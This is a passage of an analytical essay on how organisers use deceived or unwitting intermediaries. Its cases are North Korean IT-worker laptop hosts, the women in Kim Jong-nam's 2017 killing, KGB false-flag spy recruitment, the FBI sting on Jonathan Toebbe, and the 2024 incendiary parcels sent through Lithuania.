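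Hiding North Korea's role may have kept the hosts' pay low. A host who thinks he is helping Chinese programmers get around hiring rules may accept a few thousand dollars, while a soldier who knew he was raising money for North Korea's weapons programme might refuse or demand much more. The figures in the table aren't enough to confirm this. The Wang group, whose manager knew of North Korea's role, got a higher share than Chapman but a lower one than Travis, and the published figures don't show how the group divided its money.

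The hosts could also have stolen from the workers. Employers paid salaries into bank accounts in the Georgia men's names, and Chapman deposited workers' pay cheques in her own account before sending the money on. The workers couldn't sue her for keeping it. Her fees averaged about $4,900 a month over three years, so a $10,000 cheque equalled about two months' fees. Stealing one would make sense only if she expected the work to end soon.

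Each side could also report the other, but the hosts had more to lose. They lived in the United States and could go to prison, while the workers were in countries where the FBI couldn't easily arrest them and would mainly lose their jobs if exposed. The published documents don't mention any worker threatening to report a host, though Chapman's message about federal prison suggests that she was thinking about the danger.

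The hosts ended up owing far more than they were paid. The judge ordered each of the Georgia men to forfeit roughly all the money earned in his name, which for Phagnasay was almost 200 times what he had received. Money mules can face a similar debt when a bank reverses a transfer, but these men knew they were taking part in a fraud.

Their sentences seem to have depended more on the scale of the fraud and their part in it than on whether they knew about North Korea. Salazar and Phagnasay got probation, Travis got a year in prison, and Vong got 15 months. Chapman got eight and a half years, according to Fortune (2025). Zhenxing Wang got seven years and eight months, and Kejia Wang, who knew about North Korea, got nine years. But Kejia Wang was also the manager and had pleaded guilty to an additional charge, so even his longer sentence may have had little to do with what he knew.

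Kejia Wang had met some of the organisers in person, so he could presumably tell investigators more than a host who dealt only with screen names. But when he was sentenced in April 2026, the other eight people indicted in June 2025 were still at large.

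## The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in an airport departure hall in Kuala Lumpur. At least one of them smeared VX, a banned nerve agent, on his face, and he died within two hours. Siti Aisyah, a 25-year-old Indonesian, and Doan Thi Huong, a 28-year-old Vietnamese, said they had thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show. Malaysian prosecutors said the women were trained killers. Both cases ended in 2019 without a court deciding which account was true.

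If Siti and Doan told the truth, they thought they were only annoying a stranger, whereas the Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean IT workers knew they were deceiving an employer. The women's hidden employer was probably the North Korean state, as South Korean and American officials say, although Pyongyang denies it.

### How the women found the job

Siti worked as a masseuse in a Kuala Lumpur hotel. In the South China Morning Post's *Siti Aisyah recalls how an innocent prank went horribly wrong*, she recalled that a taxi driver approached her outside a nightclub early one morning in January 2017 and said a Japanese client wanted someone for a reality show. The client, "James", said he made prank videos for YouTube. He paid her 400 ringgit (about $100) for about 15 minutes of smearing baby lotion on three men's hands in a shopping mall. She normally earned 20 ringgit per massage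 customer.

James was really a North Korean. Police first identified him as O Jong-gil, according to TRT World's *North Korean suspects named in Kim Jong-nam murder trial*, but later testimony identified him as Ri Ji U.

Doan had more reason than most people to find such an offer normal, because in 2016 she had acted in two real prank videos for a Vietnamese YouTube channel, whose owner said he paid her about $13 for each. That December she met "Mr Y", a North Korean called Ri Ji Hyon, in a Hanoi bar. Her account of what followed comes mostly from her police statement, which her lawyer read out in court. Mr Y first took her to Kuala Lumpur, where she gave a European man in a supermarket a surprise kiss. The man told her off, but Mr Y still paid her $20 for the failed prank and $250 as her January salary, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Doan, 2 others came to Malaysia a month before Jong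 Nam murder* (2018).

### The rehearsals

Lawyers and police described these jobs in court:

| Date in 2017 | Woman | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Siti | Kuala Lumpur shopping mall | 400 ringgit ($102) |
| 5 January | Doan | Kuala Lumpur supermarket | $20, plus $250 salary |
| 6–9 and 15 January | Siti | Hotels, malls and the airport in Kuala Lumpur | 650 ringgit ($165) a day, including taxi fares |
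| Late January | Siti | Phnom Penh airport | $600 |
| 2 February | Doan | Hanoi airport | $100 |
| 3, 7 and 11 February | Siti | Kuala Lumpur airport terminals | $550 |
| 11 February | Doan | The terminal where Kim died | Not reported |

KSL's *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks* gives Siti's January pay in Kuala Lumpur, Rappler gives the Phnom Penh fee, and The Star's *Siti Aisyah used baby oil during reality show trial runs* (2018) gives the February fee. Including a $200 bonus she says she received two days before the killing, Siti earned about $2,300. Doan's known pay was $370. Air fares and hotels would have added to the cost, but using the two women in the assassination was still very cheap.

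Siti told police about 14 pranks in Kuala Lumpur and three in Phnom Penh. The chief investigator, Wan Azirul Nizam Che Wan Aziz, testified that he couldn't confirm they had happened because there were no recordings or witnesses (Gulf Times, *Murky details emerge in Kim Jong-nam's murder*). The evidence for Doan's rehearsals is better because airport cameras filmed her touching strangers' faces in Hanoi and Kuala Lumpur.

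According to the defence, the rehearsals made an odd act routine. Siti began by rubbing lotion on strangers' hands in a mall, then moved on to smearing their faces from behind at airports. By February she had done this so often that a request to do it to another traveller needed no special explanation. A prank show is also one of the few jobs in which an employer can ask someone to touch a stranger and leave without explaining.

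Before relying on each woman, the handlers could also see whether she would turn up and follow instructions, and how she reacted when a target got angry. The reshipping service SWAT USA similarly tested its mules by sending them fake jewellery. Siti seems to have realised that she was being tested, but not what for. After a prank on 7 February, she wrote on Facebook that she hoped to "gain their trust" and have her contract extended.

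The pranks also made the job seem harmless to the women. Siti sometimes questioned it, but James told her it was for a big Japanese company and that such pranks were popular in Japan, and by then she had seen that nobody got hurt. She told her parents about the new job, and a friend teased her about being "a cute comedienne".

The cover story also made it easy to call off an attempt. On 8 February another handler, Hong Song Hac, whom Siti knew as "Chang", gave her 4,000 ringgit ($1,020) to buy tickets to Macau, where Kim lived, but cancelled the trip the same day. Siti thought a shoot had been cancelled, whereas a hired killer would have realised that something had gone wrong.

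The rehearsals required money and close supervision. Reshipping gangs could replace unpaid mules every month, but Kim's killers needed particular women to be available and keen on a day that depended on his travel plans. Paying the women promptly helped to ensure that they were.

### At the airport

Siti had celebrated her birthday the night before and arrived an hour late. Chang was waiting in a coffee shop, and they sat there for about 90 minutes until he told her the target was coming. He said the man was an arrogant boss at his company who might get angry, so she should do the prank and get away quickly. Mr Y told Doan a different story. In her police statement, quoted by The Malaysian Insight (2018), she said the man was supposed to be an actor working for Mr Y's company. The women had separate handlers and probably little chance to compare what they had been told.

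Security cameras recorded Doan grasping Kim's face from behind, but showed Siti only as a blurred figure running away. Siti told the South China Morning Post that Doan reached Kim first, that she herself froze two steps from him, and that she ran because he looked angry. However, Kim told an airport worker that one woman had attacked him from behind and "another one closed his eyes", according to TRT World's *Two women plead not guilty to killing North Korean leader's half-brother*. Experts testified that there was VX on both women's clothes. Siti's lawyer, Gooi Soon Seng, replied that the shirt police had recovered carried none of her DNA and that the traces on it could have come from other substances, according to The Irish Times' *Kim Jong-nam murder suspects were trained assassins, Malaysian court told*.

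Siti was late and may have frozen, which are examples of the unreliability that Andrew Flood described in the *Diaz* drug case. Prosecutor Wan Shaharuddin Wan Ladin argued similarly that there was no room for failure and that only trained people could have carried out the attack. But using two women made failure less likely. If each had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of both failing would be 9%. The handlers could also correct mistakes, at least until the women set off towards Kim.

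The four men police named as suspects changed their clothes and left Malaysia that day. Siti bought clothes, had lunch and went back to her hotel.

### What their behaviour showed

In closing arguments, reported in Macau Daily Times' *Prosecutor*, Wan Shaharuddin said that the women had aimed for Kim's eyes, used force and then hurried to wash their hands, and that their faces showed no humour. He thought the prank story was invented to cover up the murder, and that a masseuse or an actress could have been leading a double life.

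Leaving quickly was evidently part of the prank routine. Radio Free Asia's *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says* describes a film in which Doan touches a Vietnamese civil servant's face and walks away within seconds. He came to no harm. Some commentators had doubted the women from the start. The Asia Society's *Kim Jong-nam's Murder* argued that genuine pranksters would have stayed and laughed with their target, which Doan did not do in Hanoi either.

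The hand-washing is harder to interpret. Doan told police that the liquid was oily and smelly, and that she went to a toilet on another floor because Mr Y had told her to leave the scene immediately. Her lawyer Naran Singh said that someone who knew she had poison on her hands would have run, not walked. These are reasonable explanations, but Doan also said that she had used baby cream two days earlier and hadn't washed it off. She could have washed her hands this time simply because the liquid was different, but the liquid could also have made her realise that something about this prank was different.

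Her actions after the killing are better evidence for the defence, because they came before her arrest and don't depend on her word. On 15 February she returned to the same terminal, where an officer recognised her from the footage by her blue pouch and striped shoes. Free Malaysia Today's *Jong Nam murder* (2017) reports that the officer could not explain why she had returned. According to her statement, she had come to make another video because Mr Y hadn't paid her for the one on 13 February, but his phone was off. She had kept her clothes from the day of the killing, and her flight home was not until 23 February. Ng's *Kim murder suspect thought face-smearing was prank* (2018) reports that the chief investigator agreed she could have fled and got rid of the clothes if she had known about the poison.

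Doan went back to the scene in the same shoes, which makes much more sense if she was an actress trying to get paid than if she was a trained assassin. An assassin might have been told to behave normally, but would hardly have needed to do that.

The rehearsals do little to settle which account is right, because they fit both. The charge sheet called the "prank practice" preparation for the murder, and trained killers would have practised too. Siti's messages to friends about "shooting" are more useful, since they show what she was telling people before anyone accused her. She could have been building a cover story, but she would have had to keep it up with friends and family for weeks.

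Another possibility is that one or both women suspected something without imagining a murder. Siti told the South China Morning Post that she hadn't really believed she would become famous and was "thinking only about the money". This possibility helped neither side much in court, because prosecutors needed to prove an intention to kill and the defence wanted to show complete innocence.

### Why no court decided what they knew

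On 16 August 2018, Judge Azmi Ariffin ruled that there was enough evidence to infer a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and the four North Koreans. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Judge finds conspiracy to kill Kim Jong Nam with nerve agent* reports that the prank explanation did not persuade him. He inferred that the women intended to kill Kim because they aimed for his eyes and then rushed to the toilets, and said they now had to explain their conduct. He thought they had chosen toilets on different floors to avoid arrest if Kim saw them, according to Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018). He couldn't rule out a political assassination, but found no firm evidence of one.

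The judge ruled that the women had a case to answer before hearing their evidence. They intended to testify under oath, which might have changed his mind, but they never got the chance.

On 11 March 2019, the day the defence was due to begin, prosecutors withdrew the charge against Siti without giving a reason, and the judge released her. She received a discharge not amounting to an acquittal, so prosecutors could in principle charge her again. According to the Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer*, Malaysia's attorney general had written to Indonesia's government that the decision took account of the two countries' "good relations". The evidence against Siti was weaker than the footage of Doan, which might have justified treating the two women differently.

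Prosecutors at first refused to do the same for Doan. After pleas from Vietnam's government, they offered her a lesser charge of causing injury by dangerous means, and she pleaded guilty on 1 April. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months in prison, counted from the date of her arrest. With the usual one-third reduction, she left prison in early May.

Her guilty plea doesn't settle what she knew. She admitted the new charge, that she had "intentionally caused injury" with VX, but BenarNews' *Murder Charge Dropped for Second Defendant in Killing of Kim Jong Nam* (2019) reports that her lawyers still maintained she didn't know what the substance was. A murder conviction would have carried a mandatory death sentence, while pleading guilty meant going home in about a month, so even an innocent person would have had strong reason to take the plea.

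If the women were deceived, they were innocent agents, and no court has tried the men who used them.

### Did their silence matter?

Gooi told the South China Morning Post that the planners weren't worried about the women, who knew nothing about the plot and "could never have exposed them". This is only partly true. The women couldn't explain who had ordered the killing or why, but they could describe the people who had hired them and tell police the aliases, meeting places and dates. Siti also had photographs and videos of James on her phone.

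The handlers also exposed themselves by coming to the airport. Someone had to identify Kim, supply the liquid and send the women towards him at the right moment, and cameras recorded the men there. An operator who emails instructions to money mules from another country avoids this risk but has much less control over what happens.

The planners mainly needed the women not to raise the alarm during the few hours it took the men to get away. Police arrested Doan two days after the killing and Siti that night, by which time the four suspects had gone. Siti went shopping after the attack, whereas a woman who knew she had committed murder might have panicked or demanded a seat on one of the flights.

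Gooi, a defence lawyer, believes the original plan was for Kim to die on the plane, so that doctors would attribute his death to a heart attack. This is a guess, but such a death would have given nobody a reason to question the women. Kim instead reported the attack to airport staff within minutes.

Unlike a fraud gang, North Korea could also protect people who hadn't left in time. It stopped Malaysian diplomats and their families from leaving Pyongyang. Malaysia then handed over Kim's body and let three North Koreans who had been hiding in their country's embassy go home. The Los Angeles Times reported that two of the three had appeared in airport footage from the day of the killing, although Malaysian police said they had already taken statements from them.

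The women's silence would still have had some value, because once police had connected the killing to North Koreans, Interpol issued notices for the suspects, and Malaysia expelled the ambassador and ended visa-free travel. But the damage to relations was not permanent. Radio Free Asia's *Malaysian Lawyer in Kim Murder Case Links Nerve Agent to 'War Declaration'* reports that in 2018, before the judge had ruled on whether the women had a case to answer, Malaysia's prime minister announced that the country's embassy in Pyongyang would reopen.

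## False-flag recruitment: spies who served the wrong country

Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong said they did not know they were committing a crime. Spies recruited under a false flag know they are committing one, which makes them witting agents, but they are wrong about which country or cause gets the secret papers they copy.

That mistake can be very useful to the hidden employer. During the Cold War, a West German nationalist who hated communism was unlikely to spy for Moscow at any price, but he might have spied gladly, and for little money, for a group of German patriots. By posing as that group, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, could exploit his loyalty to Germany, at least until he found out.

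### A club of old officers

Yuri Drozdov, a KGB general who ran spies living abroad under false identities, claimed to have recruited people under a false flag inside the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Espionage History Archive's *Operation Scorpion* (2015) translates a 1995 article from the German magazine *Focus*, based on his memoirs and interviews with him.

At the end of the 1960s, the KGB wanted to replace Heinz Felfe, a valuable source in the BND whom the West Germans had caught. It knew that the BND employed former officers of Hitler's security services and that many of the staff still believed in a Greater Germany. So the KGB invented a secret club of former army officers who had returned from South America and planned to found a right-wing organisation.

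In 1970 a man calling himself Hans Puschke began courting Heidrun Hofer, a 30-year-old BND secretary whose father had been an army captain under Hitler. He told her he belonged to the club and that information from her office would help it. She gave him West Germany's crisis plans, missile positions and secret NATO plans.

Two years later the club recruited a BND officer of about 35, whose father had been a more senior officer in the same army. A KGB man using the name Walter brought him to Innsbruck, in Austria, where Drozdov met him at the railway station as "Baron von Höhenstein". Drozdov spoke fluent German and had taken acting classes. He recalled that the recruit was obviously proud to be joining the conspirators. At a safe house they agreed on how the recruit would pass on documents, and Drozdov sent his regards to the recruit's father. The KGB called him D-104.

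Hofer's part of the story is better supported than the rest, because the West Germans caught her in December 1976 after a tip from a defector. (*Focus* also gives the year as 1967, which must be an error, since she hadn't yet met Puschke.) She jumped from a sixth-floor window during questioning and was badly injured. The case lapsed in 1987 without a trial to test the evidence.

The BND assumed that Hofer had been working for East Germany, a natural guess because East German officers had a reputation for courting West German secretaries under invented names and affiliations. If Drozdov is right, investigators were still wrong about her employer after they caught her. Hofer might not have been able to correct them even if she answered honestly, since Puschke had told her about a club of German officers and had not mentioned Moscow.

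The only evidence for D-104 is Drozdov's word. *Focus* found no evidence that the BND had ever identified D-104, and Drozdov wouldn't say which department the agent had worked in. A former CIA specialist told the magazine that the story might be the KGB veterans' revenge on the BND, or an attempt to ruin somebody there. Drozdov would have had nothing to lose by inventing a mole, and the story could have kept the BND searching for a traitor for years.

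Drozdov's explanation of Hofer's role is also somewhat doubtful. He told *Focus* that the net around her was meant only to protect the real source. But according to the same article, she handed over NATO secrets, and the KGB learned from her whom else it could recruit. She seems to have been a valuable agent whom the KGB lost, and Drozdov may have later presented the loss as a planned sacrifice.

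The KGB closed the club soon after Hofer's arrest. By then, Drozdov said, D-104 had long known what kind of organisation he had joined. The KGB told him that if he behaved quietly, nothing would happen to him. Whatever loyalty had brought him to Innsbruck, he had been committing treason for about four years and could hardly report the KGB without confessing.

Unlike an innocent money mule, a false-flag recruit has a guilty secret as soon as they hand over the first document, because spying is still a crime when the spy is wrong about the employer. The hidden employer can therefore appeal to the recruit's loyalty at first and use blackmail if that fails.

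### The Austrian adviser

The KGB used another such case to train its officers. The Interpreter's *How a Soviet Triple Agent Recruited New Spies in the West* (2020) describes a secret 1965 teaching text about an adviser in the Austrian president's office, whom it calls Hans Adolf Baumgarten.

Soviet agents first offered Baumgarten money, but he refused. They then learned that he was a German nationalist who had opposed Hitler and wanted Austria to join a democratic West Germany. The KGB decided to recruit him by posing as West German intelligence.

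"Safo", a journalist in Austria, was unusually well suited to the job. He had worked for Moscow since about 1939, had infiltrated Hitler's military intelligence during the war, and had since joined the BND because of that record. He took an acquaintance of Baumgarten's to a ski resort, where the acquaintance introduced the two men without knowing that the meeting was planned. Safo later published some of what Baumgarten told him and offered him a modest fee, which Baumgarten accepted after protesting.

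The BND then ordered Safo to actually recruit Baumgarten. If he had obeyed, the BND would have received the secrets and might have exposed the KGB's operation. Instead, Safo recruited Baumgarten in the BND's name, secretly recorded their conversations, and edited the tapes so that Baumgarten seemed to refuse. Baumgarten believed he was working for the BND, but Safo sent the edited tapes to its head as proof that the recruitment had failed, and the BND believed them.

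The deception had a serious drawback because Safo could only ask for things West Germany might plausibly want, such as information on Austria's dealings with communist countries. Moscow hardly needed that. It wanted to know about Austria's dealings with the West, but a question about those would have sounded strange coming from Bonn.

Safo therefore spent several months preparing Baumgarten for the truth. He feigned black moods and drunken fits of self-reproach, and complained that West Germany had become dependent on America and was bringing back former Nazis, without mentioning that he was, in a sense, one himself. This weakened Baumgarten's confidence but didn't change his mind. In the end Safo and his superiors used the evidence of Baumgarten's treason to force him to keep spying, which he did "bitterly and reluctantly", in the article's words.

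According to the article, they played him the edited tapes. These would be odd evidence of treason, since he refuses to spy in them. But the tapes could have shown him that the BND did not know he was working for it, and so could not be expected to help him.

Whether to tell such a recruit the truth depends on how much the false flag restricts what he can supply. Let *a* be the value of what he supplies while deceived, *b* the value of what he could supply if he knew the real employer, and *L* the loss if he reacts by going to the authorities. If the chance that he stays is *r*, telling him pays when

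*rb* − (1 − *r*)*L* > *a*, or *r* > (*a* + *L*) / (*b* + *L*).

Suppose *b* is 10 and *L* is 5. If the false flag limits the recruit to almost useless material, so that *a* is 1, the KGB should tell him the truth if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that he will stay. If *a* is 9, that chance must be more than 93%. Baumgarten's case resembled the first. D-104's may have been closer to the second, because a club of anti-communist officers could plausibly ask for the BND's files on the Soviet Union.

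*L* could be large, since a recruit who discovers that he has been helping a country he hates may want revenge. Neither D-104 nor Baumgarten took revenge in these accounts. But recruits who stayed are probably overrepresented in a general's memoirs and a training text, so these sources are a poor guide to how often people react angrily.

The Interpreter notes that false names make the Baumgarten story impossible to check, but considers it unlikely that the KGB would have invented a case for internal teaching. A defector from one of the KGB's successor agencies also confirmed that the text is genuine. The story could still be exaggerated, since Safo tells much of it himself and officers have reason to impress their superiors.

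### Borrowing fear

The KGB sometimes posed as another organisation to exploit people's fear of it. The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018) summarises a 1988 overview of how to get agents into American embassies and offices in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. Americans there had orders not to meet Soviet citizens except on business, and very few sympathised with Moscow, so the overview recommends that recruiters pose as representatives of a European company, an oil-producing country, a Palestinian group or the local security service.

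In one of the overview's examples, "M", an officer in the local counter-intelligence service, secretly worked for the KGB. He recruited "K", a technical employee at an American consulate, in the name of the local service. K helped the KGB with an "operational and technical measure", probably the planting of listening devices. The Americans found the hidden equipment but could not connect it to the Soviet Union. K never gave M away, because he feared what the local service would do to him.

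K may have felt no loyalty. According to the overview, local staff were likely to regard working for their own country's security service as an "inevitable necessity". A foreign intelligence service can seldom punish a consulate employee in his own country, but M's colleagues could, and K thought he was dealing with them. The KGB benefited from their threats, much as YMCO's mules may have behaved honestly for fear of a company that didn't exist.

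According to the overview, false flags "create their own huge volume of work" and KGB officers in the region rarely used them. Finding and recruiting someone who could recruit others took two or three years, and he might not be useful for a long time after that. From 1980 to 1983, these specialist recruiters brought in only 15% of new agents, while the KGB's own officers brought in more than 80%.

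The recruiter also needed a cover that would explain his absences and extra income. The KGB had one recruiter take ten months of journalism training, then got him a job in television. His wife was pleased with the better pay and asked fewer questions about his evenings.

People deceived by a false flag may need less supervision, but the recruiters who knew they were working for the KGB needed the same supervision as other witting agents. A local businessman who was cultivating an American secretary under the flag of a European firm falsely reported that they were lovers. The KGB discovered the lie only after she had found a rich man to marry and lost interest in the businessman, who admitted that he had lied out of male pride. Another recruiter kept making excuses to put off the decisive conversation and eventually confessed that he didn't dare have it.

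It also takes a great deal of skill. In *Observations on the Double Agent*, a CIA essay declassified in 1994, Begoum calls the unwitting double agent, who is tricked into harming the service he thinks he is helping, "an extremely rare bird". Begoum adds that a Soviet agent might truthfully claim to represent an allied communist country's military intelligence service while the KGB secretly controlled him, without even the ally knowing.

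### Israelis posing as Americans

A false flag can also harm the country the recruiters claim to represent. In *Israeli Spies Claim To Be American*, published in *Foreign Policy*, Perry (2012) reported that officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah. Jundallah was a Sunni extremist group based in Pakistan that attacked targets in Iran. The Israelis allegedly carried American passports and dollars and met Jundallah officials in London.

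Perry doesn't explain why the Israelis chose to pose as Americans. A militant Sunni group would presumably have found it much harder to accept help from Israel than from the United States, even though both were hostile to Iran.

His main sources were two serving American intelligence officers, who described secret memos from the last years of George W. Bush's presidency. One of the officers had read the memos. Four retired officers also confirmed that the operation took place. None of the six let him use their names, and the CIA and the White House didn't respond to his questions.

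A senior Israeli official called the report "absolute nonsense", according to The Forward's *Israel Denies CIA Impersonation Report*. +972 Magazine's interview with Perry, *Israel, if you want to be welcome in U.S., don't pull this*, quotes the official's argument that Meir Dagan, who ran the Mossad at the time, could not set foot in Washington if the story were true. This isn't a strong argument, because allied governments put up with a great deal from each other's spies. Ynetnews points out that Perry was an unofficial adviser to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat until 2004, which might have made him more willing to believe the story.

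The motives of his sources matter more. Reports in 2007 and 2008 had accused the CIA of backing Jundallah, and the memos cleared it by blaming Israel. American officials therefore had an interest in that explanation, whether or not it was true. With six sources, the story is unlikely to be a complete invention, but the retired officers may have got it from the same colleagues or memos.

If Perry is right, the earlier reports accusing the CIA could have come partly from Jundallah members who thought they had met CIA officers. A false-flag recruit can tell the police far more than a money mule can, and can pass a lie detector test because he believes what he is saying, but his account can still lead investigators to blame the wrong country.

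The United States would have borne much of the harm from the operation. An intelligence officer told Perry that the White House worried it was putting Americans at risk. The operation also strained U.S. relations with Pakistan, which was under pressure from Iran to act against Jundallah. The Mossad could accept these risks more easily than the CIA because they fell mostly on others.

### Who can check whom

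Intelligence services know that volunteers may be plants, and they have the people and archives to check. The Interpreter's *KGB Training Manuals Revealed* (2018) summarises a 1971 manual on the subject. One of its examples is "Guber", a German lieutenant who surrendered to the Soviets in 1943 and seemed a committed anti-fascist. In 1950 Soviet intelligence began training him as a spy and looked into his past. He had named a Munich dentist as his father, but the dentist's neighbour said the man had no children. An old accountant from the university Guber claimed to have attended still had its wartime lists of ration cards, and Guber's name wasn't on them. Guber confessed that the British had sent him.

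Even so, these checks can clear a double agent or reject a genuine volunteer. The 1988 overview describes an agent, "B", who became a recruiter for the KGB. Its officers tested him with difficult assignments and sent him packages that would show whether anyone had opened them. He passed for six years, then left the country. Two years later the KGB obtained documents proving that local intelligence had controlled him from the start. In 1973 the KGB's chief in Mexico City turned away Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, because his offer seemed too good to be true. Agee then took the names of 250 CIA operatives to the Cubans.

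An individual recruit usually can't do any of this. Hofer had no archive in which to look up Hans Puschke, and the Americans who hosted laptops for remote IT workers could not have inspected their employer either. Asking around is dangerous for someone whose work is illegal. A recruit mostly has to rely on what the handler says and does, so anyone who can imitate the handler, whether a spy or a police officer, can take over.

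### How the FBI became a foreign government

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, thought about this danger more carefully than most. In April 2020 he mailed documents to a foreign government and offered to sell it more. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), the FBI affidavit that led to his arrest, calls the country "COUNTRY1", but The Maritime Executive's *Husband and Wife Each Get 20 Years for Selling Nuclear-Sub Secrets* identifies it as Brazil.

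The FBI's representative in that country obtained the package in December 2020. Six days later an undercover agent posing as the buyer wrote to Toebbe, who called himself Alice. Because Toebbe had already chosen whom he wanted to work for, the FBI could simply answer his letter, without inventing an employer or persuading him to trust one.

Toebbe had enclosed a memory card with encryption keys, including a private key for his correspondent, "Bob". The encryption could therefore show that he was writing to someone who had the card, and the FBI had the card.

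He also suspected from early on that he was dealing with an impostor. In March 2021 he wrote that he had to consider "the possibility that you are not the person I hope you are". He tried several precautions:

| What Toebbe wanted | What the FBI did | What this could show |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 in cryptocurrency before he supplied anything | Offered $10,000 and paid it in June | The buyer had some money |
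| To choose the place where he would leave documents | Insisted on choosing | Nothing, though a trap was still possible |
| A visible signal from the country's building in Washington | Placed one at a site linked to the country on 29 and 30 May | The buyer had access to the site |
| Payment before he sent each password | Paid $20,000 in June and $70,000 in August | The buyer would pay for documents |

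The signal persuaded him, and on 31 May he wrote that he was now comfortable enough to reveal that he lived near Baltimore. He had earlier refused to visit any site the buyer picked, because an enemy would want him to do that, but over the summer he left memory cards at three sites the FBI had chosen. His wife Diana went with him to the first two and appeared to be keeping watch.

A signal like this is good evidence only if an impostor would struggle to produce it. Suppose Toebbe thought there was a 50% chance that the buyer was genuine, and that a genuine buyer would put up the signal 90% of the time. If an impostor could manage it only 5% of the time, seeing the signal should have raised his confidence to

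0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%.

If an impostor could also do it 90% of the time, his confidence should have stayed at 50%.

Toebbe feared that an enemy had intercepted his letter. A lone eavesdropper would have had trouble getting a signal into a foreign government's building, but Toebbe seems to have overlooked the possibility that the foreign government would help the FBI. Van Tromp doesn't explain how the FBI arranged the signal, but its undercover agent had promised one from inside the country's main building, and the country's officials had received the package. Most likely, they gave it to the FBI and cooperated. If so, Toebbe's test did show that the country was involved, but he mistook this for proof that it was on his side.

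His argument about money failed for a similar reason. In a letter he left in July, he wrote that American agents might spend $10,000 or $20,000 on bait but would never hand over $100,000, and that the buyer's payments so far fit a trap. The next payment was $70,000, which brought the total to $100,000. The FBI had good reason to spend it, since the documents concerned submarines that cost about $3 billion each. His doubts also came too late, because agents had already watched him leave the first memory card, hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, on 26 June.

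Police using a false flag avoid most of the problems that the KGB faced. They need only proof of the sale, so they can ask for whatever the pretended buyer would want. They have to keep up the pretence only until they have enough evidence, which in this case took about nine and a half months from the first email to the arrests in October 2021. The recruit is under arrest by the time he learns the truth, so his anger does no harm.

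The Toebbes pleaded guilty, but a judge rejected their first plea agreement as too lenient, and they pleaded guilty again in August 2022. Jonathan received a prison sentence of 19 years and 4 months and Diana one of 21 years and 10 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and his wife sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

Toebbe had asked for $5 million in all, so he was not acting out of loyalty to Brazil, but he had become fond of his handler. In the letter he left in August, he thanked his "friend" for his bravery and imagined them one day sharing a bottle of wine in a café and laughing about what they had done.

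## Operations divided among couriers: the parcel fires of 2024 and Ukraine's drone attack of 2025

In July 2024, parcels posted in Lithuania caught fire in Germany, Poland and Britain. Prosecutors believe Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, organised the fires and split the work among a chain of couriers. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used lorry drivers to carry drones close to Russian airbases. The drivers say they thought they were delivering prefabricated houses.

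Both operations ran the risk that Andrew Flood described in the *Diaz* drug case, and in both some of the cargo went astray.

### The parcels

Four parcels left Vilnius with the delivery companies DHL and DPD. One caught fire at Leipzig airport on 20 July, one in a lorry near Warsaw on 21 July and one in a Birmingham warehouse on 22 July. The fourth failed to ignite. Nobody was injured, according to The Straits Times' *Lithuania prosecutes five people over 2024 parcel blasts*. Notes from Poland's *Poland charges five over plot to send explosive courier packages* (2026) reports that Polish prosecutors estimate the damage at about €690,000.

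Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, counts 22 suspects in *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026). Polish prosecutors indicted five men in January 2026. The trial of five others opened in Vilnius on 17 April, according to Blackburn (2026) in *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia*. The men in Poland face up to life in prison, and those in Lithuania up to ten years. All ten deny the terrorism charges and say they did not knowingly work for Russian intelligence, according to UA.News' *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases*.

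Russia denies any involvement. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, suggested that the accusation was fake news or "blind Russophobia".

### Who carried what

*Crossing NATO Lines*, by Flis, Gielewska and colleagues, is the fullest account of the chain. The investigation, by journalists from Poland, the Baltic states and an exiled Russian outlet, draws on documents and interviews with intelligence officers and the suspects' relatives. Much of it has not yet been tested under cross-examination.

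| Person | Alleged part | Who recruited or instructed him | What he is said to have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrei Baburov | Found helpers in Riga | His old submarine commander, he says | Says he didn't know about the explosives; Lithuania suspects him of organising the transport |
| Vasilijs Kovačs | Drove the cargo from Riga to Vilnius twice | Baburov, his son's godfather | Says he thought he was carrying massage pillows |
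| Vyacheslav Chebanenko | Prepared the parcels in June | "Jarik Deppa", a Telegram account | Allegedly handled the devices |
| Vladislav Barkov | Moved the cargo between cities | "Jarik Deppa" | Not reported |
| Vladyslav Derkavets | Prepared the parcels in July | "Warrior", another Telegram account | Allegedly handled the devices |
| Aleksandras Šuranovas | Posted the parcels | A coordinator on Telegram | Allegedly gave a false name when posting them |

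The organisers recruited some strangers through the messaging service Telegram and paid them several hundred to several thousand dollars a job, often in cryptocurrency. Eurojust notes that many of the suspects were poor or otherwise vulnerable. Derkavets had already worked as a money mule. He and a school friend had found a job on Telegram withdrawing cash and converting it into cryptocurrency for someone they didn't know. Flis and colleagues report that the two learned only in court that the money came from text-message fraud. A Polish court sentenced Derkavets to two years and ten months. Before the sentence became final, he took another job on Telegram from a stranger, who used the name "Warrior".

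In Riga, the organisers relied on friendship. Baburov, a businessman in St Petersburg, says that his former submarine commander, Aleksandr Miroshnikov, wanted a parcel taken to relatives in Vilnius and passed the request on through another old shipmate. Baburov asked Kovačs, and later used photographs from their navy days to persuade a retired sailor, Alexander Katser, to help. Re:Baltica's *Russian Saboteurs Sent Exploding DHL Packages in Europe via Riga* (2025) quotes Baburov as saying he couldn't refuse because "the commander asked". These accounts mention no payment to the old sailors. A friend's request made the errand seem safe, as it did for the British money mules who trusted people they knew from school.

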